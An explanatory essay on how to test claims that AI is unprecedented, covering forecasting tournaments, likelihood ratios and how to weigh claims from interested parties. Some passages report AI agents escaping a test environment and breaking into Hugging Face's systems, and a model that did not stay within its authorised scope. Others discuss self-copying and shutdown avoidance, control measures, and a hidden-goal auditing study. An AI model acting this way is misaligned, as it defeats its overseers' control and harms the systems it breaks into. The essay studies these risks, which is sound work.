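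| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort was about 0.25, far below 1, which means that more code is of little use unless people put more effort into reviewing and releasing it. The number of new apps rose in three of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps didn't rise in any of them.

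This strongly supports the view that human stages hold back the gains, though the study covers only public code, not the private software companies write for themselves. It also gives the other side some support, because the effect on releases has tripled, from about 10% with autocomplete alone, as the tools have taken on later stages of the work. If they take on reviewing too, the limit could move again, though customers would still have no more hours in which to use apps.

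Other figures can also support either side. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half of all firms would use AI in under five years. Electric motors took about 20 years to go from supplying 5% of the power used in American factories to supplying half. But a firm that uses AI to write one advertisement may count as a user, while a factory that installed motors had usually made a large investment. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on profits stayed at 37%. Vinsel (2026) told a conference of historians in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people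 were adopting AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

Revenue is the best evidence for faster change. The AI Futures Project suggests that what users will pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to them. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, as does a Reuters report that put Anthropic's figure above $65 billion at the end of July. If both are right, the two companies' combined revenue equals about 0.4% of American GDP. That is too little to transform the economy, but it would reach about 4% if their revenue tripled in each of the next two years.

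The journalist Derek Thompson thinks the labour market looks normal so far, with average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. Younger workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any other technology has.

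### Attackers don't wait for adoption

Thompson accepts the argument about jobs but not the argument about safety. He thinks AI is abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers didn't expect, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. In a May 2026 response in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Safety in such cases depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares.

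They prefer to strengthen defences, and use nuclear weapons to show why restricting AI would be difficult. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, so governments could limit who had one, though at enormous cost. AI has no such bottleneck, and rival countries can match the best models within months. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone, but it also makes the nuclear record less reassuring about AI, since scarce materials are probably part of the reason only nine countries have the bomb.

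To control AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend ordinary engineering methods, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They write in their 2025 guide that keeping control this way doesn't seem particularly hard. The methods are sensible, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, so even a leading developer had not managed to apply them reliably.

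Their original essay also leaves out military AI, which they say involves secret capabilities and needs deeper analysis. The AI Futures Project considers armed forces one of the three most important users of AI, along with governments and AI companies. The evidence for slow adoption comes mostly from hospitals, factories and offices. Armies and AI companies may have fewer reasons to wait.

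## Predictions that could fail

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly, while the AI Futures Project expects AI companies to set off a loop of self-improvement within years. They can't both be right, but waiting will settle the question only if each side says beforehand what it expects and makes a prediction that would probably fail if its view were wrong. People who write nothing down tend to conclude that events have proved them right.

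The philosopher Karl Popper thought that this risk of failure made a theory scientific. In 1919, he compared Einstein's theory of gravity with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save one. Adler's theory could explain both, so neither was evidence for it. Einstein's theory implied that light passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice as much as Newton's physics suggested. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse that May and got roughly Einstein's figure.

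Popper called such predictions risky, meaning that we would expect them to fail if we didn't believe the theory. Suppose the council's engineers claim that their survey makes their road an exception, and predict that it will come within 10% of its budget. About 40% of ordinary roads do that anyway, so success would multiply the odds of their claim by a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. They would do better to predict the depth of the rock in 30 trenches that nobody has dug yet. If predictions from a poor survey would be right only 2% of the time, success could multiply the odds by up to 50.

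Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, adds that a claim passes a severe test only if the test would very probably have exposed a flaw in the claim had there been one. If the engineers dig all 30 trenches right beside holes they have already drilled, their predictions will look precise, but they would come true even if the survey was useless everywhere else. Someone who makes 50 vague forecasts and later quotes the three that worked out would also appear to succeed without any skill at forecasting.

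### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the largest attempt to get both sides of the AI dispute to write down their forecasts, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute paid them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It also rewarded them for guessing what others would forecast, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction.

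The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median estimates for the period to 2100:

| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
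| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Four months of argument barely changed either group's views. Scott Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten that the groups got similar results on questions with a clear record, such as global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed mainly about claims that something unprecedented would happen, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by AI.

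Evidence on whether the superforecasters or the experts gave the better estimate has to come from questions that resolve before 2100, and the tournament included many of those. If people are still here in 2100, survival will have been about 1.03 times as probable on the superforecasters' estimate as on the experts' (99.62% ÷ 97%), which is almost no evidence. If AI has killed everyone, the ratio will be about 8 in favour of the experts, but nobody will be alive to calculate it.

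### What had happened by 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament sets out the results. Four of them concern what AI can do. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school mathematicians, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

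| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The ratios measure how much better the experts' picture of AI progress predicted the results than the superforecasters' did. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who had trusted both groups equally in 2022 should favour the experts' picture by about 65 to 1.

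The four results aren't independent, though, because much the same advances in language models raised all four scores. Suppose all four depended only on whether language models took off, and the superforecasters put the chance of that at 10% and the experts at 25%. The four results together would then have a ratio of 2.5, the same as one result alone. The true ratio is somewhere between 2.5 and 65, and probably nearer 2.5. Nobody can calculate it, because the forecasters gave a probability for each question but not for all four together.

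The experts didn't predict the results either. They gave each of the four outcomes less than a 50% chance, and the Olympiad gold less than 10%. Someone who had put all four at 60% would have beaten the experts by about as much as the experts beat the superforecasters.

These questions also test views of AI progress, not views of extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. So even if surprising results completely convinced them that AGI was coming by then, their estimate would still be a third of the experts' 3%, because their doubts are mostly about what happens after AGI arrives.

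Experts are not necessarily better forecasters in general. Both experts and superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. One possible explanation is that experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen.

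Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

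The success of the simple rules gives the outside view some support, but they did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change can't help anyone spot the exceptions. A useful test of a novelty claim therefore needs a question on which the claim and the simple rules lead to different predictions.

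The institute had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust. But when it sorted the participants into four groups from least to most accurate, the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. Neither sceptics nor people worried about AI can therefore claim that the better forecasters share their view. With just 38 questions, though, only a strong link would have shown up.

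More of the forecasts will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. If he hasn't, it will be only 1.09 in favour of the superforecasters' view, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

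### Searching for a question that would change minds

In the spring of 2023 the institute brought together 22 people in two groups, sceptical and worried, whose final median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI were 0.12% and 20%. It asked them to find questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls between pairs from opposite sides. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

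By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. The debate itself seems to have persuaded almost nobody. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring.

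Participants proposed dozens of questions, and estimated for each one how likely a "yes" was and what they would believe after it. The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could do three things: make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. These are the answers of one typical pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael:

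| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance of a "yes" and Yael 31.5%. If we use a compromise probability of about 22%, the gap between their views shrinks on average by roughly one percentage point, or about 5%. A "yes" would drive them further apart, but they expect to converge because a "no" is more likely and would make Yael worry less.

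So the best question anyone found closes a twentieth of the gap. The share is small partly because of how probability works. If Blake's fellow sceptics put the risk at 0.1%, they can see at most a one in ten chance that they will soon put it at 1% or more. If they thought the chance was 50%, their estimate today would have to be at least 0.5%. People who are very sure always expect to stay that way, and we can learn little from that about how far a real surprise would move them.

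The median sceptic gave a "yes" on METR's question a 1% chance, compared with 25% for the median worried participant, and said a "yes" would raise their estimate of catastrophe about tenfold, to 1%. Two disasters caused by AI, the second worse than the first, would have raised that estimate to 1.3%. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

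The worried group also named things that would change their minds. If most people who had thought carefully about how to make AI systems pursue the right goals agreed that a proposed solution should work, the median worried participant would go down to 2%. That is a big concession, and it counts against the charge that their view is self-sealing. (The catch is that experts of the worried group's own choosing would judge whether the condition had been met.)

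Many popular topics turned out to be useless as tests. Learning whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030, or whether AI could write hit apps by itself, would not have changed the estimate of either the median sceptic or the median worried participant. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If several well-known researchers on AI safety halved their estimates, the worried group's estimate would drop from about 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change at all. A test that relies on the judgment of one side's experts is therefore poor, because the other side has no reason to accept the result.

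Most participants would worry more if METR found the three abilities, but a few worried participants said they would worry less, because it would show that testers were good enough to catch such things in time. Both reactions make sense, but someone who chooses between them after seeing the result can use any result to support their view. Writing down the direction beforehand, as these participants did, prevents that.

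The worried group was more willing than the sceptics to trust long theoretical arguments. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the EA Forum suggested also checking whether the group trusts such arguments on every subject, which would be consistent, if perhaps mistaken, or only about AI, which might be special pleading. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue from theory, because the record supports the other side. That is true, but the first reader could still ask how the worried group's theoretical arguments have done on other subjects.

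### What the events of 2026 imply

Several of the questions from 2023 now look closer to an answer. One was whether, by 2030, a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior". Qualifying behaviour includes hacking on its own initiative and getting around its developers' attempts to restrict it. The worried group's median forecast was 30% and the sceptics' was 5%.

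After the attack on Hugging Face and an agent's escape from its internet restrictions, OpenAI stopped a training run, paused other work with its most capable models and shelved a release. Whether this counts as a "yes" depends on whether pausing a model is the same as disabling it, and on whether agents that a company has told to hack are hacking on their own initiative. If it does count, the worried group had thought it six times as likely as the sceptics had. But the median sceptic had said that a "yes" would raise their probability on the main question only to 0.20%, while the median worried participant would go to 30%. Events like these can clearly favour one side's forecasts and still leave the two sides further apart on the main question.

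The question about METR's three abilities sets a higher bar because it requires all three. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has gone some way towards acquiring resources, but the break-in doesn't show that it can keep itself running while people try to switch it off. The break-ins also caused far less harm than participants meant when they asked about "warning shots", which was 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days.

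Another question was whether AI would solve one of a handful of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. OpenAI claims that a model it hasn't released has produced a result on one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move. If mathematicians accept it as a full solution, the sceptics will deserve more credit than the worried group, because they gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of the problems and the worried group gave it only 10%. Neither group expected the answer to change its estimate of the risk of catastrophe much. The median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% with a solution and 0.10% without one. So people who treat each astonishing result in mathematics as a blow to the sceptics are mostly arguing against a view that these sceptics didn't hold.

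It's harder to find out whether the sceptics have changed their minds. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute asked a few of the tournament's participants again in May 2023, and most still held the same views. On the forecasting site Metaculus, by contrast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition of AGI is demanding: AI must outdo nearly all professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

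Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected slower AI progress than the experts did, so they seem to have caught up, though the people and definitions differ. This update concerns timing, and there is no reason to expect their view of the danger to change much. The earlier group raised its estimate of extinction risk only to 1% when assuming AGI by 2070.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, answers questions about AI repeatedly over several years. It also shows how easily a survey can mislead. Panelists were asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario had come closest to the truth, and the average answer was 23%. An early report presented this as a 23% chance that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. But if every panelist were certain that 23 of 100 colleagues would choose the rapid scenario, the average would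 also be 23%, even though everyone would be sure that most of the panel would not choose it. After criticism, the institute corrected the wording.

### Forecasts that people made in public

Individuals and small groups can test novelty claims too. In late 2021 Yudkowsky argued about the pace of AI with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Both took the dangers seriously, but Christiano expected fast, fairly smooth improvement, with plenty of visible progress before anything drastic, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. They looked for a disagreement that would be resolved soon, and settled on whether an AI could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at under 8% and Yudkowsky at over 16%.

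AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Christiano had agreed in advance that this would count as evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, with a likelihood ratio of at least 2, and had said it might raise his own estimate of a sudden takeoff from about 30% to 50%. Their exchange is a good model for testable predictions because the question was public and dated, both men gave numbers, and Christiano said beforehand how much he might change his mind.

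A single test like this also provides only limited evidence. Yudkowsky thought AI probably wouldn't win gold, but he gave it a higher chance than Christiano did. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right about the pace of AI should now favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take six or seven independent results like that, and the two men have found it hard to agree on even a few questions to test their views.

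The AI Futures Project took a bigger risk with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes month by month how AI might surpass people by the end of 2027. Some of its forecasts were numerical, so the group could grade them. It found that by the end of 2025, progress on those measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and it later put the figure at about 75%. If the whole scenario unfolded at 65% of the predicted pace, the events of December 2027 would happen in about spring 2029. At 75%, they would happen in late 2028.

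The grade is evidence against the scenario as written, but it supports the general idea that AI is improving very fast. How strongly it supports that idea depends on what sceptics would have predicted for the same measures, and few of them had published numbers to compare. The group also graded its own predictions. More importantly, people disagreed least about the 2025 part of the scenario. The controversial part comes later, when AI takes over AI research and people lose control of it. A good grade for 2025 doesn't show that the later predictions are right.

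Sceptics could make many more testable predictions. Someone who says that AI is a normal technology could predict what share of released software AI will produce without human review in 2028, or how many jobs will exist in a particular occupation exposed to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have come close by saying that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, though a date and a number would make that a better test.

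### Dangers that might give no warning

One objection is that this approach suits gradual dangers better than sudden ones. If an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to win, the years before a catastrophe will look the same as they would if no catastrophe were coming. Rosenberg and colleagues found that this was one of the differences between the two sides. Sceptics expected dangers to become apparent while people could still deal with them, but some worried participants didn't.

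The objection is right that a catastrophe doesn't become less likely just because it would be hard to test for. But most people who worry about AI think warnings are possible and might not come, and they can estimate how likely that is.

Suppose a worried expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks something like METR's three abilities has a 50% chance of showing up in tests by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the abilities show up, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and she should raise her estimate to about 56%. If they don't, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, and she should lower it to about 12%. So she should worry less if the abilities haven't appeared by 2030, even though she allowed for a 50% chance that a catastrophe would come without that warning.

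The median worried participant in 2023 was far less responsive than that, estimating 25% if METR found the abilities and about 23% if it didn't. This is partly because some participants would move their estimates in opposite directions, which the medians don't show.

If the expert insists there is no chance of a warning, years without one can't count against her claim. She then has only her original theoretical arguments and the evidence about how fast AI is improving. Sceptics who find those arguments unconvincing have no reason to change their minds.

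Researchers can also test part of the sudden story, which depends on AI systems being able to hide what they want or what they can do, and on people failing to notice. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams that didn't know the goal to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth team, which failed, had no access to the model's inner workings or its training data, and most outsiders don't either.

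## Novelty claims from people with something to gain

Few people can examine the best AI models closely, so most of us rely on what others say about them. Nearly everyone who speaks about AI has something to gain. A claim is weaker evidence if the speaker would have made it even if it were false.

Suppose a phone maker has launched 20 phones and called every one revolutionary, although only two were. The company would use the word either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and its next advertisement leaves the chance that the phone is revolutionary at 10%. Now suppose a reviewer uses the word for 80% of the phones that deserve it and 5% of those that don't. Her ratio is 16, so her verdict raises the odds from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%. The company's advertisements would be uninformative even if its staff believed every one of them.

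Most speakers are less predictable than that. If a company calls 95% of its real breakthroughs unprecedented, along with 60% of its ordinary products, its use of the word multiplies the odds that a product is a breakthrough by about 1.6 (95% ÷ 60%). If it launches a product without using the word, the odds fall to an eighth of what they were (5% ÷ 40%), so we learn more when speakers pass up a chance to boast than when they take it.

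This discount applies only to claims that listeners have to take on trust. Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is the ad hominem fallacy. If OpenAI publishes a proof that a computer can check line by line, what the company gains from it has no bearing on whether the proof is sound. The speaker's interests still matter for the parts nobody else can check, including what the speaker left out. A drug company can describe one good trial accurately and not mention four bad ones.

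### Who gains from which claim

AI companies gain when investors and customers think their systems are powerful. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an enzyme system that might be useful for editing genes. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly afterwards, although no journal had reviewed the work. But AI companies also want governments to believe they have their systems under control, so it's worth comparing what they tell investors with what they tell regulators.

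People who warn about AI gain attention, donations and the feeling that their work may save the world, and some have jobs that depend on the danger being real. Sceptics gain readers and a reputation for being level-headed. Firms that would have to pay to comply with safety rules gain if governments think AI is a normal technology, whether or not the researchers who argue for that view also stand to gain.

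Pointing out one side's interests does little to show whether its claim is right. A sceptic who discounts warnings because safety researchers need funding, but takes a software company's word that no rules are necessary, is guilty of special pleading.

### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think even warnings of disaster help sell AI. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that turns a seller's inflated claims into fears. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* links the idea to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, a claimed power that Doctorow calls a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta controls our minds is repeating the claim Meta makes to investors.

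A Vice podcast with Vinsel as guest applied the idea of criti-hype to talk of AI killing everyone. Vinsel also thinks criti-hype wastes researchers' time. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his complaint that academics who condemn the harms of technology often study the newest and most hyped technologies, which few people use yet, instead of what is hurting people now.

The standard example is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. In August, two recent graduates published their own copy of the full model, and in November OpenAI released the original, saying it had seen no strong evidence of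 misuse.

The staged release of GPT-2 gave OpenAI enormous publicity, and the danger didn't appear. But OpenAI had said from the start that it wasn't sure it was making the right decision, and described the release as an experiment in how to publish such work. It also worked with universities that looked for misuse, then reported that there was little to find. A company that only wanted to frighten people had no reason to do that. A cautious company or a publicity-seeking one could have held GPT-2 back, so the decision is weak evidence of either motive.

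Defenders of the warnings argue that the warnings are older than the products. Yudkowsky was arguing about the dangers of advanced AI in 2005, when there were no chatbots to sell. Defenders also argue that other industries don't advertise this way, since no airline boasts that its planes might crash. Critics can answer that an airline whose planes crash is bad at its job, while an AI that can break into computers is good at something customers may want. They can add that strict rules may suit big companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to afford compliance.

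The critics' answer works for warnings about what AI can do but works badly for warnings that its makers can't control it, because few companies would buy an AI that ignores its instructions.

The charge that a company's warning is marketing can also become impossible to disprove, if a critic treats the company's silence as a cover-up. Even if every warning were an advertisement, the danger could still be real. The critics have shown that a company is about equally likely to warn of a danger whether or not it is real (a likelihood ratio close to 1), which does not affect the other evidence.

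### Two scores for the same model

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that players have to work out without instructions, as 99.9%, but doesn't explain how the test was set up. ARC Prize, which makes the test, gives two sets of scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each comes from a different harness, the software around a model that controls things like what it remembers from one move to the next.

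| Reasoning effort | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July that the standard harness was unfair. OpenAI's engineers found that the harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also cut off the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

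OpenAI gains from this argument, but it's a good one. The code is public, and ARC Prize itself got the 99.9% when it ran the test with OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize also has a good reason for keeping the standard harness. It wants to compare every company's models under the same conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way.

The widely reported comparison was misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. TNW adds that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness Nvidia built, so a near-perfect score sets Astra apart less than it seems to.

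TNW also reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that the company had changed five figures after publication. Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A rival model's reported score on a mathematics test dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Some changes helped Anthropic's models, and OpenAI said that most tests vary by a few points from run to run. That may well be true, and it's a reason not to trust small differences in a company's own table.

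ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It also admits that it was wrong to expect AI to need more moves than people even on games it could solve. With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize has an interest in claiming that its tests still show something AI can't do, so its admission is stronger evidence than praise from OpenAI would be.

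### Who discovered the enzymes?

The evidence for Anthropic's enzyme claim is harder to check. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in DNA and later adapted to edit genes.

According to Scripps News, the scientists asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that attack bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that session records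 show Claude recognising the repeats directly from the DNA.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that this was essentially the same finding as his own unpublished research, and that he had put drafts of his dissertation and his analyses into his private Claude account. He told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He said Anthropic might somehow have trained the model on it, but he thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) covers the dispute.

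Anthropic made at least three claims, and the dispute affects each one differently:

- The pattern exists. Mestre's objection supports this, because he says he found the same thing.
- It was new. It may have been new to the published literature, but if Mestre is right, Anthropic wasn't first.
- Claude found it largely by itself. Anthropic gains most from this claim, and outsiders can check it least, because the company holds the records.

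On the third claim, Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said it isn't unusual for two groups to reach the same result. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London called letting the model judge what was interesting "a real shift", but thought most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do.

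Mestre has an interest too, since he wants credit for his doctoral work. But he admits that he can't prove the more serious accusation and favours the milder explanation, which makes him more believable.

Anthropic's next biology claim, in November, concerned vaults, hollow barrel-shaped particles whose purpose is unknown. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that Claude searched 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the main vault protein in 29 large groups of bacteria. The team produced usable protein from 15 of the candidates in the laboratory, and seven of those formed vault-like particles, an experiment other laboratories can repeat.

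Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, found the result very exciting. But he said it was hard to tell how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money. We normally expect an adviser to praise the product, so his doubt deserves more weight than an outsider's.

### Statements that cost something

A statement is more credible if making it has a downside that someone who didn't believe it would have been unlikely to accept. Three statements from September 2026 seem to have had some downside for the speaker.

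In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. A doubling would have impressed investors, but it was also the main condition for what Anthropic had defined as a dramatic acceleration, and reporting one would have brought pressure to slow down. Since the statement was convenient with regulators, it's hard to call it a sacrifice. Anthropic later told investors that it might "imminently" meet the conditions, which is compatible with the earlier statement, though each statement suited its audience.

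OpenAI gave up more when, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that earns billions from its models loses money by holding one back, so the tests probably did go badly. Still, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, releasing the model might have cost even more. Safety can also be a more flattering reason for a delay than poor performance.

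Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had been there four months, and that employees must stay six before they own any shares. Coxon pointed out that he no longer gained anything from a higher valuation for Anthropic. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he also called for coordination and perhaps a pause, which would be unlikely to raise their price. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes his posts as saying "This is not a marketing stunt."

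Suppose one in 20 researchers who believe such a warning would give up their shares to make it, compared with one in 1,000 who don't believe it. Then Coxon's resignation multiplies the odds that he is sincere by 50. But sincere people can be wrong. If 60% of researchers in his position would believe the warning if the danger were real, and 30% would believe it if it weren't, then knowing for certain that he believes it only doubles the odds that it's true.

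Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that even this is too generous. He accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt, but says that Coxon held them before he joined either company and had help with publicity from people who share them. This is one critic's reading, and Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, has interests of his own. If he is right, Coxon's belief doesn't come from anything he saw at work, and his having worked there adds little weight to it. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His concern was what the pressure to race would lead to.

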